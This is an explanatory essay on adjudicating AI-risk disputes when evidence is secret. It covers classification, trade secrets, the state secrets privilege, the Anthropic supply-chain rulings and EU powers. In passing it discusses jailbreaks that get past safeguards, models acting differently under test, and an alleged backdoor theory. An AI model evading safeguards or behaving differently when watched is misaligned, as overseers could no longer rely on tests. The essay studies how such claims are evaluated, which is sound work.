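# Adjudicating disputes over AI risk when the key evidence must stay secret

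## What is disputed, what is secret and what a fair ruling needs

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Claude Fable 5, a new AI model from the American company Anthropic, and the company responded by switching the model off for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and the company denied that the weakness officials had described to it orally justified recalling the model.

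A week later Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that the country had "no neutral way to settle it". Courts have long ruled on evidence that one side would not disclose, in cases about weapons, intelligence and industrial processes. Their procedures are the obvious place to look for a way to settle disputes about AI models, although nobody designed them for that.

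### Withheld models and safety claims

A safety claim is a statement that an AI model is or is not dangerous in a stated way. It may concern what the model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to prevent misuse) hold. When the model is on public sale, anyone who doubts the claim can test the model. A withheld model is unreleased, restricted or suspended, so not everyone disputing a claim about it can test it. Anthropic has an internal model, known as Model 2, that it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

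Withholding a model also removes the evidence that comes from ordinary public use, which people easily overlook. The non-profit METR, which tests AI models, examined Anthropic's case that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, carried little risk of sabotage. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

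The remaining evidence includes model weights, transcripts, test results and attack methods. The weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy can run the model and, with some work, train its safeguards away. Transcripts record what people or test programs typed and what the model answered, so they may contain private conversations or dangerous instructions. Test results are mostly scores, which mean little without the questions, the grading rules and the exact version of the model. The most important attack methods are jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A working jailbreak is the best proof that a safeguard fails, but it can also be used to get past that safeguard.

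Developers tend to publish their scores but not the details needed to check them. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists what a reader would need to check various claims. For example, to check a claim that outside testers found a model gave no serious help towards weapons of mass destruction, a reader needs the test protocol, the threshold for "serious" and the reason for that threshold. Developers almost never publish the protocol or the reason. The paper calls the general pattern an evidential inversion: the more consequential a claim is, the less of its evidence anyone else can reproduce. It is a position paper promoting a remedy, but it draws on a separate survey, the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which companies averaged 40 points out of 100.

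### Three reasons for secrecy

Some of this evidence is secret because a government has classified it on the grounds that its release could harm national security. In the United States, *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows information to be classified only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. The information must fall into a listed category. One of these, the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems relating to national security, is broad enough to cover much of what a hacking test of an AI model reveals. The official classifying the information must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. A company's private test log therefore does not become classified merely because it is alarming, though a spy agency can classify its own test of the same model from the start.

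Government testing of that sort is growing. Ten days before the Fable 5 suspension, President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directed agencies to build a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models and to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". An agency could therefore hold a score that the model's developer has never seen.

Obama's order forbids officials to classify information to hide an error, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition. But it encourages only people who already have authorised access to challenge a doubtful classification. Official warnings can also turn out to be wrong. In 1971 Solicitor General Erwin Griswold gave the Supreme Court a secret brief on the eleven items that the government considered most harmful in the Pentagon Papers, a leaked history of US policy in Vietnam. The government lost, the papers were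 published, and Griswold later wrote that he had "never seen any trace of a threat to the national security" from their publication. The legal scholar Kwoka recounts this in *The Procedural Exceptionalism of National Security Secrecy* (2017).

Evidence may also be secret because someone owns it. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and training methods, filter designs and in-house test questions can all qualify. Unlike an engineer holding classified information, the owner of a trade secret may show it to anyone. A court can also compel the owner to disclose it under a protective order, which lets named people see confidential evidence on condition that they neither reveal it nor use it elsewhere. But Martinez points out in a law-review note that developers often license other firms' proprietary information under non-disclosure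 agreements, so a developer willing to disclose information may still be barred by contract from doing so.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's text, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but lets them redact what they must to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. An outsider who sees only the redacted version cannot tell whether the stated reasons are true. METR could check the reasons given for redactions in the Opus 4.6 report because Anthropic gave it the full text. Anthropic had made five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought they were reasonable on the whole, but one of the four passages contained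 commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property.

Finally, publishing evidence may help attackers, even when it is neither classified nor a company's trade secret, as with a jailbreak that a student finds at home. The harm comes from spread, so a judge can safely look at the jailbreak, and so can the developer's engineers, who need it to repair the safeguard. The risk depends on how many copies exist and who guards them. The danger may also pass, since a jailbreak loses most of its use to an attacker once the developer has blocked it, though instructions for making a pathogen do not go out of date in that way.

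One document can fall under all three. Suppose an agency and a company jointly test whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, and write up the results in ten pages. Page two lists the warning signs that weapons scientists look for, which the government has classified. Page five explains how the company's filter picks out suspicious conversations, which is a trade secret. Page eight reproduces the prompts that got past the filter, along with the model's answers. If the agency declassifies its list, the company still objects to releasing page five, and even if the company drops its objection, page eight is as dangerous as before. An adjudicator therefore has to review such a document passage by passage, much as US agencies already mark classified documents portion by portion. Separating the passages does not always work, however, because officials may also classify a collection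 of harmless items when together they reveal something that no single item does.

The example resembles a real case. Anthropic has described building a filter for nuclear weapons queries with the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy. The agency had to protect classified information, and the company had to protect its users' data. So the agency wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed sharing, and the company tested its filter on hundreds of invented prompts. The filter caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons queries and flagged no innocent ones. In live use it did flag some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, an error the test had not revealed. Substitute evidence of this kind can protect both sides' secrets, but it is less realistic. The arrangement also relied on both parties wanting the filter to work,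 and opponents in a lawsuit have less reason to write shareable versions of their evidence for each other.

### Why each side normally sees the other's evidence

American courts rely on adversarial hearings. Each side's lawyers investigate the facts, present them and challenge the other side's case, and the judge decides based on what the parties have presented. In an inquisitorial system, which is usual in continental Europe, the judge leads the investigation. Kwoka traces the American preference partly to a belief that a contest between the parties brings out the truth, and partly to the view that people with something at stake have a right to be heard and to run their own case.

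Letting a developer contest the evidence can help establish the truth about an AI model. An official may think a transcript is damning because it shows a model finding a flaw in some software. The developer's engineers would know to give the same request to older and weaker models, which an official working alone might never think to do. If those models also find the flaw, the transcript is much weaker evidence than it seemed. But Kwoka cites research suggesting that contest works badly in court when a case depends on the general state of the world rather than on something particular to the parties. Whether any safeguard in the industry can withstand every jailbreak is such a question, and the two sides may not between them provide the best available answer.

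US courts have a settled routine for ordinary secrets, such as a client's letters to a lawyer. A party that withholds a document must say so and describe it well enough for the other side to dispute its secrecy. If doubt remains, the judge can read the document in camera, which means in private. The Supreme Court in 1976 called this "relatively costless and eminently worthwhile". Evidence is ex parte when one side gives it to the judge and the other side is neither present nor told what it contains. Much secret evidence is both in camera and ex parte, but a closed hearing attended by both sides' lawyers is only in camera. Most of the loss in accuracy comes from hearing evidence ex parte, because nobody present then has a motive to look for mistakes.

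According to Kwoka, courts mostly don't follow this routine when the government claims national security. They tend to conclude that the parties cannot argue over the secret, and then often decline to examine it closely themselves. The evidence therefore stays secret by default, and the lawsuit may end before the court considers the underlying dispute. Kwoka is arguing for reform, and others defend the state secrets privilege, the US government's right to keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security. Still, this means the reason for secrecy can matter more to the outcome than the strength of the evidence.

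When the evidence is incomplete, the outcome also depends on the burden and standard of proof. The party with the burden of proof loses if the matter remains in doubt. The standard of proof is how sure the adjudicator has to be. In most American civil cases the standard is a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. If an adjudicator who has seen everything puts the chance that a model gives attackers serious help at 30 per cent, the developer wins on that standard whichever side has the burden, since the government cannot show danger and the developer can show safety. If the developer had to prove safety with 95 per cent certainty, it would lose on the same evidence. In its verdict on Opus 4.6, METR called the risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible". Whether a company may sell a model with that verdict depends on the standard, and more testing would not necessarily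 settle the question.

The burden of proof also determines whether withholding evidence is an advantage. If the party without the evidence has to prove its case, the party that holds the evidence can win by saying nothing. Vishwarupe and colleagues want scientific conferences to put the burden on the party that holds the evidence. Authors who cannot show their evidence for a claim, even to confidential reviewers, could still mention the claim as context, but could not use it to conclude that a model is below a threshold of danger.

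### Six tests of a procedure

A procedure for settling a safety claim must provide more than a neutral person's opinion. The six tests below set out what else it needs. They conflict with one another, because each additional person who can examine or answer the evidence could also leak it.

1. Does the neutral party see the decisive evidence? That party may be a judge, an expert or an outside evaluator, meaning an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety evidence. A summary written by one side is not enough. What is decisive depends on the claim: for a test score it is the questions and grading rules, for a jailbreak the method itself.

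2. Can it test that evidence? METR learned from the Opus 4.6 report that Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on the model's ability to work alone was a small survey of its own employees. METR doubted that such a survey would reliably catch worrying new abilities, but reading a report cannot supply the missing measurement. For that, somebody skilled has to use the model, in the version under dispute.

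3. Is it independent of both sides? Money matters here, and so does the power to appoint the neutral party or cut off its access. Hadfield observes that the strongest independent testers survive on whatever access they can negotiate. Government testers may stand too close to the other side. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) cites the favourable opinion that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation formed of the model's safeguards, and that centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls.

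4. Can the losing side answer? Nobody knows in advance which side that will be, so both need enough of the opposing case to contradict it. A developer can do little with the bare news that a jailbreak exists. With the prompt and the model's reply, it can try to reproduce the result and compare other models.

5. Does the ruling bind? METR's reviews are advice, which a developer or a government may ignore. Executive Order 14409 likewise provides for a voluntary framework and disclaims any mandatory licence for new models. A procedure can reach the right answer and leave the dispute where it was.

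6. Can outsiders see enough to trust it? They need not see the secret. METR reports on the scope of a developer's cuts, on whether the stated reasons hold, on whether the balance with the public interest is fair and on whether the missing text bears on its disagreements with the developer. A similar statement heads METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents inside four companies: except where the report notes otherwise, no further redacted information was important to the conclusions. The White House has been less forthcoming. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026 and had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders had no means of knowing how hard the tests were to pass.

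## Stating the question and finding a body that can answer it

"Too dangerous" mixes claims of fact with a view about how much danger is acceptable. Evidence can settle only the claims of fact, so an adjudicator first has to separate the two. The factual part usually reduces to one or more of four questions, each shown here with an invented example.

| Question | A version that evidence could settle | Evidence needed |
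|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | With its safeguards off, does the June version break into the test network in at least 10 of 20 attempts? | That exact version, the tasks, the tools and computing time allowed, full transcripts |
| How often do its safeguards fail? | Can a skilled attacker with one week get usable answers to more than 5 of 100 banned requests? | Access to the model with safeguards running, the attack methods, a rule for what counts as usable |
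| How does it tend to behave? | In ordinary office work, does it delete files without permission in more than one task in 10,000? | Logs of real use, and tests that resemble real use |
| Does it add risk beyond models already public? | Do novices finish a laboratory task more often with this model than with the best public one? | The same test, run the same way on both models |

Each example specifies a setting and a threshold, and most also specify a version, a user or a budget. If the parties leave these unspecified, they can give opposite answers and both be right. For instance, a developer may be reporting on novices who attacked the public version, while an agency is reporting on experts who used a copy without safeguards.

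One success on a capability test shows that the model can do the task, but repeated failures may only mean that the testers prompted it badly or gave it too little computing time. Anyone who claims that a model cannot do something therefore has to show how hard the testers tried.

If 300 independent attempts to jailbreak a model's safeguards all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number of attempts). At that rate, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers may do better, because they learn from their failures. A single working jailbreak is not enough to estimate a success rate.

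Behaviour is even harder to measure, because worrying acts are rare and a model may act differently when its input looks like a test. Logs of real use are the best evidence, but there are few of them for a model withheld from release.

A comparison with public models can end a dispute quickly. Anthropic used one in its defence of Fable 5 in June, when it maintained that the reported vulnerabilities were minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. But the baseline changes with every release. If regulators clear each model because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the total risk can grow substantially without anyone ruling on it.

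The remaining question is how much risk is acceptable. Even if both sides agree that a model raises a novice's chance of making a toxin from 2 to 3 per cent, another test won't resolve whether to allow the model. That depends on how many people might try, how many could die, what the model is good for and who has the authority to weigh these things. A legislature can settle some of this in advance. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But it sets no probability threshold, so somebody still has to decide what likelihood is unacceptable.

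### Whether a claim is true and whether an official had grounds for it

Suppose an official bans a model after three government scientists report that it can design a pathogen, and a year later careful tests show that it cannot. A court deciding whether the claim was true would rule for the developer, but a court deciding whether the official had adequate grounds could well uphold the ban because of the scientists' reports. The standard of review is how closely a court examines someone else's decision. American courts reviewing federal agencies mostly consider only whether the official had adequate grounds.

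The usual standard comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs how federal agencies act. It lets a judge set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's lawsuits, lists the grounds: the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that runs counter to its own evidence. The challenger has the burden of persuasion. The judge considers whether the administrative record, meaning the papers the agency had when it decided, permitted the decision, and will normally disregard a test that the developer runs afterwards.

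A court can also strike down a ban on a model that really is dangerous if the official's reasons are missing or contradict the record, and the official may then issue the ban again with better reasons. In both cases the court leaves the safety claim undecided. A sensible argument for this restraint is that judges have no laboratory and elected governments answer to voters for national security. But a developer who wants a neutral finding that its model is safe will not get one from the court.

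### The Anthropic supply-chain cases

In 2026 two courts ruled in opposite ways on separate designations of Anthropic that arose from the same dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, the company's family of models, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It did so partly on safety grounds, because it believed that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. The developer was therefore in the unusual position of warning that its own model was unsafe for a use that the government wanted it to allow.

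On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes. District courts can review designations under the older statute, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. Congress allowed only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review exclusions under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in California and the other in Washington.

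Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August. Lin found that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain backdoors. Anthropic answered these factual claims with evidence that the government did not rebut. According to that evidence, a delivered model is static, and the company cannot access it, change it, shut it down or read the department's prompts. The department and its cloud providers also test each new version before approving it.

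The government then backed away from the backdoor theory and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, giving up the claim of added risk in the table above. That left its distrust of Anthropic, which Michael had linked to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin held that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had denied Anthropic a hearing before penalising it. Lin also held that the designation failed under section 3252 and was arbitrary and capricious.

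Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The 2018 act is wider, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, so as to "deny" or disrupt its function. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit applied the wider definition and ruled for the government on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that there was "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a continuing military operation abroad.

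The ruling depended heavily on the word "manipulate". The majority took it to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and took "deny" to mean declining to grant something, with no bad motive needed for either. CCIA, a computer industry association that backed Anthropic in court, sets out this reading and attacks it in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On the majority's reading, a company that openly trains a model to refuse certain requests is manipulating it so as to deny a function.

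Katsas also answered the evidence that had persuaded Lin. Anthropic could not alter a delivered model, but it shaped each new version through training, and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The news site Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes that line from the opinion. Evidence about the current model therefore did little to help the company, because the risk lay in versions that did not yet exist and so could not be tested.

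Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In the statute, "manipulate" ends a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read it as covering only deceptive acts of subversion. That reading excludes a supplier that openly enforces its contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements described different threats.

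Others think the department identified the real danger. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief in Washington supporting the government, complained in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but a weaker reason to call the supplier a security risk. Nearly every large AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so nearly all of them could qualify as security risks under the majority's definition. The definition then does little to separate dangerous suppliers from safe ones, and the outcome depends on the Secretary's judgement that an exclusion is necessary.

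The majority said that judgement belongs to the President and the Secretary of War, who are to "determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The court treated the dispute largely as a question of acceptable risk and left it to officials. Bot Mutiny reports that the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, so the two rulings contradict each other less than their results suggest.

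The appeals court and Lin did differ over Anthropic's right to respond. Anthropic received the department's supporting papers on 19 March, after suing, and Hegseth rejected its response on 3 June. The appeals court found that this later exchange made any earlier failure to give notice harmless. Lin found that the procedural errors under section 3252 did matter.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or by the full appeals court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, counted three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings favourable to the executive, and thought a rehearing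 was likely. The request was still pending on 20 November.

Neither court tested Claude or heard an expert in person. In California both sides agreed that Lin could decide on the written record, according to Lawfare, a site about national security law. Secret evidence seems to have played no part in Washington either, although the 2018 act has detailed rules for it. The official text, govinfo's *Judicial review procedures*, entitles the company to the unclassified record, with protection for trade secrets. Any classified information in the record goes "only to the court ex parte and in camera". This material can decide the case, because the court may uphold an exclusion that has substantial support in it. The department had cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret projects after 18 months of vetting, but under this rule the company's lawyers still could not have seen such evidence.

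The government appears not to have used the provision. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists an index to the record and a 422-page public appendix, but no classified or sealed filing up to late August, a month before the ruling. The case is a useful guide to how far judges will defer to the government on whether an AI supplier is dangerous, but it provides almost no evidence of how they would handle a secret test result.

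### Who can compel the evidence

In an ordinary challenge to a federal agency, the agency assembles the record itself. The challenger can ask the judge to order the agency to add documents it left out, but judges seldom let challengers question officials or demand new documents. Review of constitutional claims is not limited to the agency's record, so Lin considered sworn statements from outside it on Anthropic's constitutional claims. Under the 2018 act, a company must petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days and cannot seek review anywhere else. Appeals courts do not hear witnesses, so the company could not cross-examine the government's testers there.

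Export-control orders are harder to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security, this power was the most likely basis for the Fable 5 order. Section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code exempts decisions under the act from the judicial review chapter of the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company cannot bring the standard complaint that the department acted arbitrarily or ignored the evidence.

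A company can still ask a court to rule that an order violates the Constitution, or that the department plainly went beyond the powers Congress gave it. In 2022, the D.C. Circuit rejected a claim of the second kind from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile maker that the department had placed on a trade blacklist. To win, a company has to show much more than that officials misjudged a danger. If a case reaches a judge, the department may submit classified information ex parte and in camera under *Judicial review of agency action*, a rule of its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rule itself creates no right to review in any tribunal.

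The department can subpoena a company's records, but the company can do little to obtain the department's test results. The company can appeal many decisions to an under secretary, but that official belongs to the same department. A company is entitled to a formal hearing on the record if it faces a civil penalty for breaking the rules, but few companies would break a national security order to get that hearing.

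A private lawsuit gives the parties far stronger tools. Under the federal rules on discovery, the stage at which each side obtains evidence from the other, either party can demand relevant documents, question witnesses under oath and ask to inspect a computer system. It can also subpoena outsiders, including a firm that tested the model. A judge can punish a party that refuses, in serious cases by entering judgment against it. The court also decides for itself whether the disputed claim is true. So if a customer sues a developer for misrepresenting how well its safeguards work, the court could answer the main question of whether they work.

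Disputes over AI risk are hard to bring to court because the person suing needs a concrete injury and a recognised legal claim, such as fraud, negligence or breach of contract. General alarm about an unreleased model is not enough. Many cases also settle before a ruling, and the evidence then often stays confidential.

Companies can agree to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker gives a binding ruling. It is attractive for technical disputes mainly because the parties can choose arbitrators who understand AI testing and agree in advance to let them run the model. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, arbitrators can summon witnesses and documents, but they need a court to enforce the summons. Several appeals courts also do not let them order outsiders to hand over documents before a hearing. Courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's ruling, but it binds only those who agreed to arbitrate,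 so two companies cannot use arbitration to lift a government ban. The public may also never learn the reasons for the ruling.

California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced AI models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models. Only the state's attorney general can sue over violations, which carry penalties of up to $1 million each, and the office can subpoena documents and testimony before filing a case. Such a case would come close to testing whether a safety claim is true. However, the act excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so a court could decide the case on the company's grounds for the statement without ruling on the model's risk.

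The European Union has given its regulator the most direct access to models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, and if these are insufficient, or if it suspects a serious risk across the Union, it can evaluate the model itself. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

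An American court reviewing an agency has nothing comparable. But the Commission both investigates and decides, so a developer has to go to the EU's courts for a neutral ruling. The Commission also cannot make the US government hand over classified findings, and its powers depend on the developer placing the model on the European market. The act's recitals exclude a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, so long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are unaffected. The Commission may therefore have no power over such a model until the developer decides to sell it.

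## When the government claims a state secret

Even a court with full power to compel evidence may be unable to get it from the US government, which can claim the state secrets privilege in a civil lawsuit. Judges created the privilege, and its modern form comes from a dispute over an aircraft accident.

### The crash behind the rule

On 6 October 1948 an engine caught fire on a B-29 bomber that was testing secret electronic equipment. The plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, and nine of the thirteen people aboard died, including three civilian observers. The observers' widows sued the government for negligence. They asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements the three surviving crew members had given to its investigators.

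According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Secretary of the Air Force filed a formal claim of privilege because the flight had been "a highly secret mission". The service's chief lawyer swore that releasing the documents would harm national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. He offered to let the widows question the surviving crew about anything unclassified. The trial judge ordered the government to show the documents to the court so he could check the claim. When the government refused, the judge treated negligence as proved and awarded damages, and an appeals court agreed.

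The Supreme Court overturned the award by six votes to three, without reading the report. Chief Justice Fred Vinson reasoned that a report on a flight to test secret electronics might well mention the electronics. He also thought the widows could manage without the report. Nothing suggested that the electronics had caused the accident, so the crew could probably explain what went wrong without revealing secrets, and the widows had turned down the chance to ask them. The widows later questioned the crew and settled for $170,000, less than the trial judge had awarded.

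In 2000, a daughter of one of the dead observers found the declassified report online. The investigators had found that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields that its own technical orders required to reduce the risk of engine fires. The families said the report contained nothing about secret equipment or activities, and that the government had deceived the Court.

The Supreme Court refused to reopen the case in 2003, and the families started again in a lower court. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022), a guide for Congress by two of its legal researchers, describes how that attempt failed too. The families had to show fraud on the court, which is much harder than showing that the original claim was mistaken. A district judge dismissed the case in 2004, partly because the report might have revealed developments in Air Force engineering even if it revealed nothing about the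 mission. An appeals court affirmed the dismissal in 2005, finding an "obviously reasonable truthful interpretation" of what the Air Force had said.

So the courts never found that the Air Force had lied. But Vinson had relied mainly on a guess that the report discussed the secret electronics, and if the families describe the report correctly, reading it would have shown him that he was wrong. The substitute he proposed, testimony from the surviving crew, was also weaker than he thought, because crew members could describe an engine fire but might not know which modifications the mechanics had skipped.

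### Making and judging a claim

Only the government can claim or waive the privilege. If it is not already a party to the lawsuit, it has to intervene to make the claim. The head of the department that controls the information must make the claim formally, after personally considering the matter.

These formalities are meant to discourage casual claims, but judges do not enforce them very strictly. When families of the victims of the September 11 attacks sued Saudi Arabia, they doubted that Attorney General William Barr had personally reviewed the FBI material he wanted to withhold. The judge accepted Barr's sworn statement that he had. However, a warning that the government may claim the privilege later is not enough. In 2012 a judge in California refused to pause a former CIA employee's discrimination suit because of such a warning, and said the parties could protect covert staff by using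 false names.

The official has to describe the kinds of information at stake and the harm that disclosure would cause. The official often files a public declaration and a more detailed classified one that only the judge sees. For a test of an AI model, the official might say publicly that disclosure would reveal which weaknesses an agency looks for, and name those weaknesses only in the classified declaration. Under a 2009 Justice Department policy, a committee also reviews each proposed claim and the Attorney General must approve it. The policy requires a risk of significant harm and forbids claims made to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment.

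The judge then decides whether the government has shown a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose matters that should stay secret for national security. Vinson modelled this inquiry on the one used for the right against self-incrimination, where a judge decides, without hearing the answer, whether answering a question could incriminate a witness. Similarly, a judge may accept a claim of privilege based on the circumstances alone.

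How closely the judge examines the government's claim depends on how badly the other side needs the evidence. If the need is great, the judge may insist on reading the evidence in private. But once the judge is satisfied that a genuine military secret is at stake, the other side cannot have the evidence, however much it needs it. A widow with no other evidence gets a more careful check of the claim than a widow with three witnesses, but neither gets the report if the claim passes that check.

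Courts do sometimes reject state secrets claims. In *Rahman v. Chertoff* (2008), travellers repeatedly detained at the border wanted to know whether they were on the government's terrorist watch list. The government said that a terrorist who learned he was on the list could change his appearance or go into hiding. A district judge answered that people who had been stopped many times would already know the government was interested in them, and ordered disclosure under a protective order. The judge could test the government's reasoning because it relied on common sense. A claim that a jailbreak success rate would help a foreign intelligence service is much harder for a judge to assess.

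Courts also try to separate secret material from the rest, for example by blacking out parts of a document. Some courts are reluctant to do this because pieces of information that are harmless alone can reveal a secret together, an idea judges call the mosaic theory. A model's overall test score might reveal little until someone combines it with the test date and the name of the agency's contractor.

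### Losing a document and losing the case

If the claim succeeds, neither side can use the evidence at all. In principle, the lawsuit then continues with the remaining evidence. Elsea and Liu describe three situations in which courts may dismiss the whole case instead.

Sometimes a plaintiff cannot make even a basic case without the secret evidence. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), people whom the CIA had targeted said that the National Security Agency had intercepted their communications. They lost because the evidence of interception was privileged.

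A court may also dismiss a case because the defendant needs the secret for its defence. In *Molerio v. FBI* (1984), a job applicant accused the FBI of rejecting him because of his father's socialist connections. The FBI said its reason was lawful but secret. The D.C. Circuit examined the reason privately, accepted it and ordered the case dismissed, since the FBI could not have presented that defence in open court.

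Finally, the secret may be so central that any trial would risk exposing it, even if both sides could avoid using it directly. Jeffrey Sterling, a covert CIA officer, lost a race discrimination case on this ground because comparing him with his colleagues would have meant discussing their missions. This ground gives judges the most discretion because they must predict what lawyers and witnesses might accidentally reveal.

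An older rule ends some lawsuits before any question of evidence arises. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the estate of a Union spy sued for his pay from the Civil War. The Supreme Court dismissed the suit because the estate could not sue on the secret contract without revealing that it existed. The Court applied this "Totten bar" again in 2005 to a couple who said they had spied for the CIA during the Cold War. A company that secretly agreed to build a hacking model for the CIA would probably face the same bar if it sued for payment. An ordinary customer suing an AI company would not, because the company sells its models openly.

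Figures on how often claims succeed are hard to interpret. Elsea and Liu call claims relatively rare. In a 2007 survey of published rulings, the legal scholar Robert Chesney, whom they cite, found that courts had been dismissing whole cases on this ground since long before the terrorism lawsuits of the 2000s. Published rulings leave out cases that people dropped when the government intervened or that the government settled to avoid a ruling. Most also concern spying, weapons and counterterrorism, so they are a poor guide to a claim's chances in a dispute over a commercial AI model.

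### Weapons that may not have worked

The closest precedents for a dispute over a dangerous model are lawsuits about faulty weapons. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired on the USS Stark, an American frigate in the Persian Gulf, and 37 sailors died. The estate of one of them sued General Dynamics, Raytheon and other companies involved in the ship's Phalanx anti-missile system and its other weapons (Burns 1990, the trial judge's ruling in *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corp*). The complaint accused General Dynamics of carrying out reliability tests negligently and concealing the results (*Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics*). This is close to an accusation that an AI developer ran poor safety tests and misrepresented the results.

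The government was not a defendant, but it intervened in August 1990 and claimed the privilege. Burns dismissed the suit. In *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corp* (Winter, 1991), the appeals court agreed because the estate could not make a basic case without the protected information. Nobody decided whether the tests had been negligent or whether the company had hidden anything.

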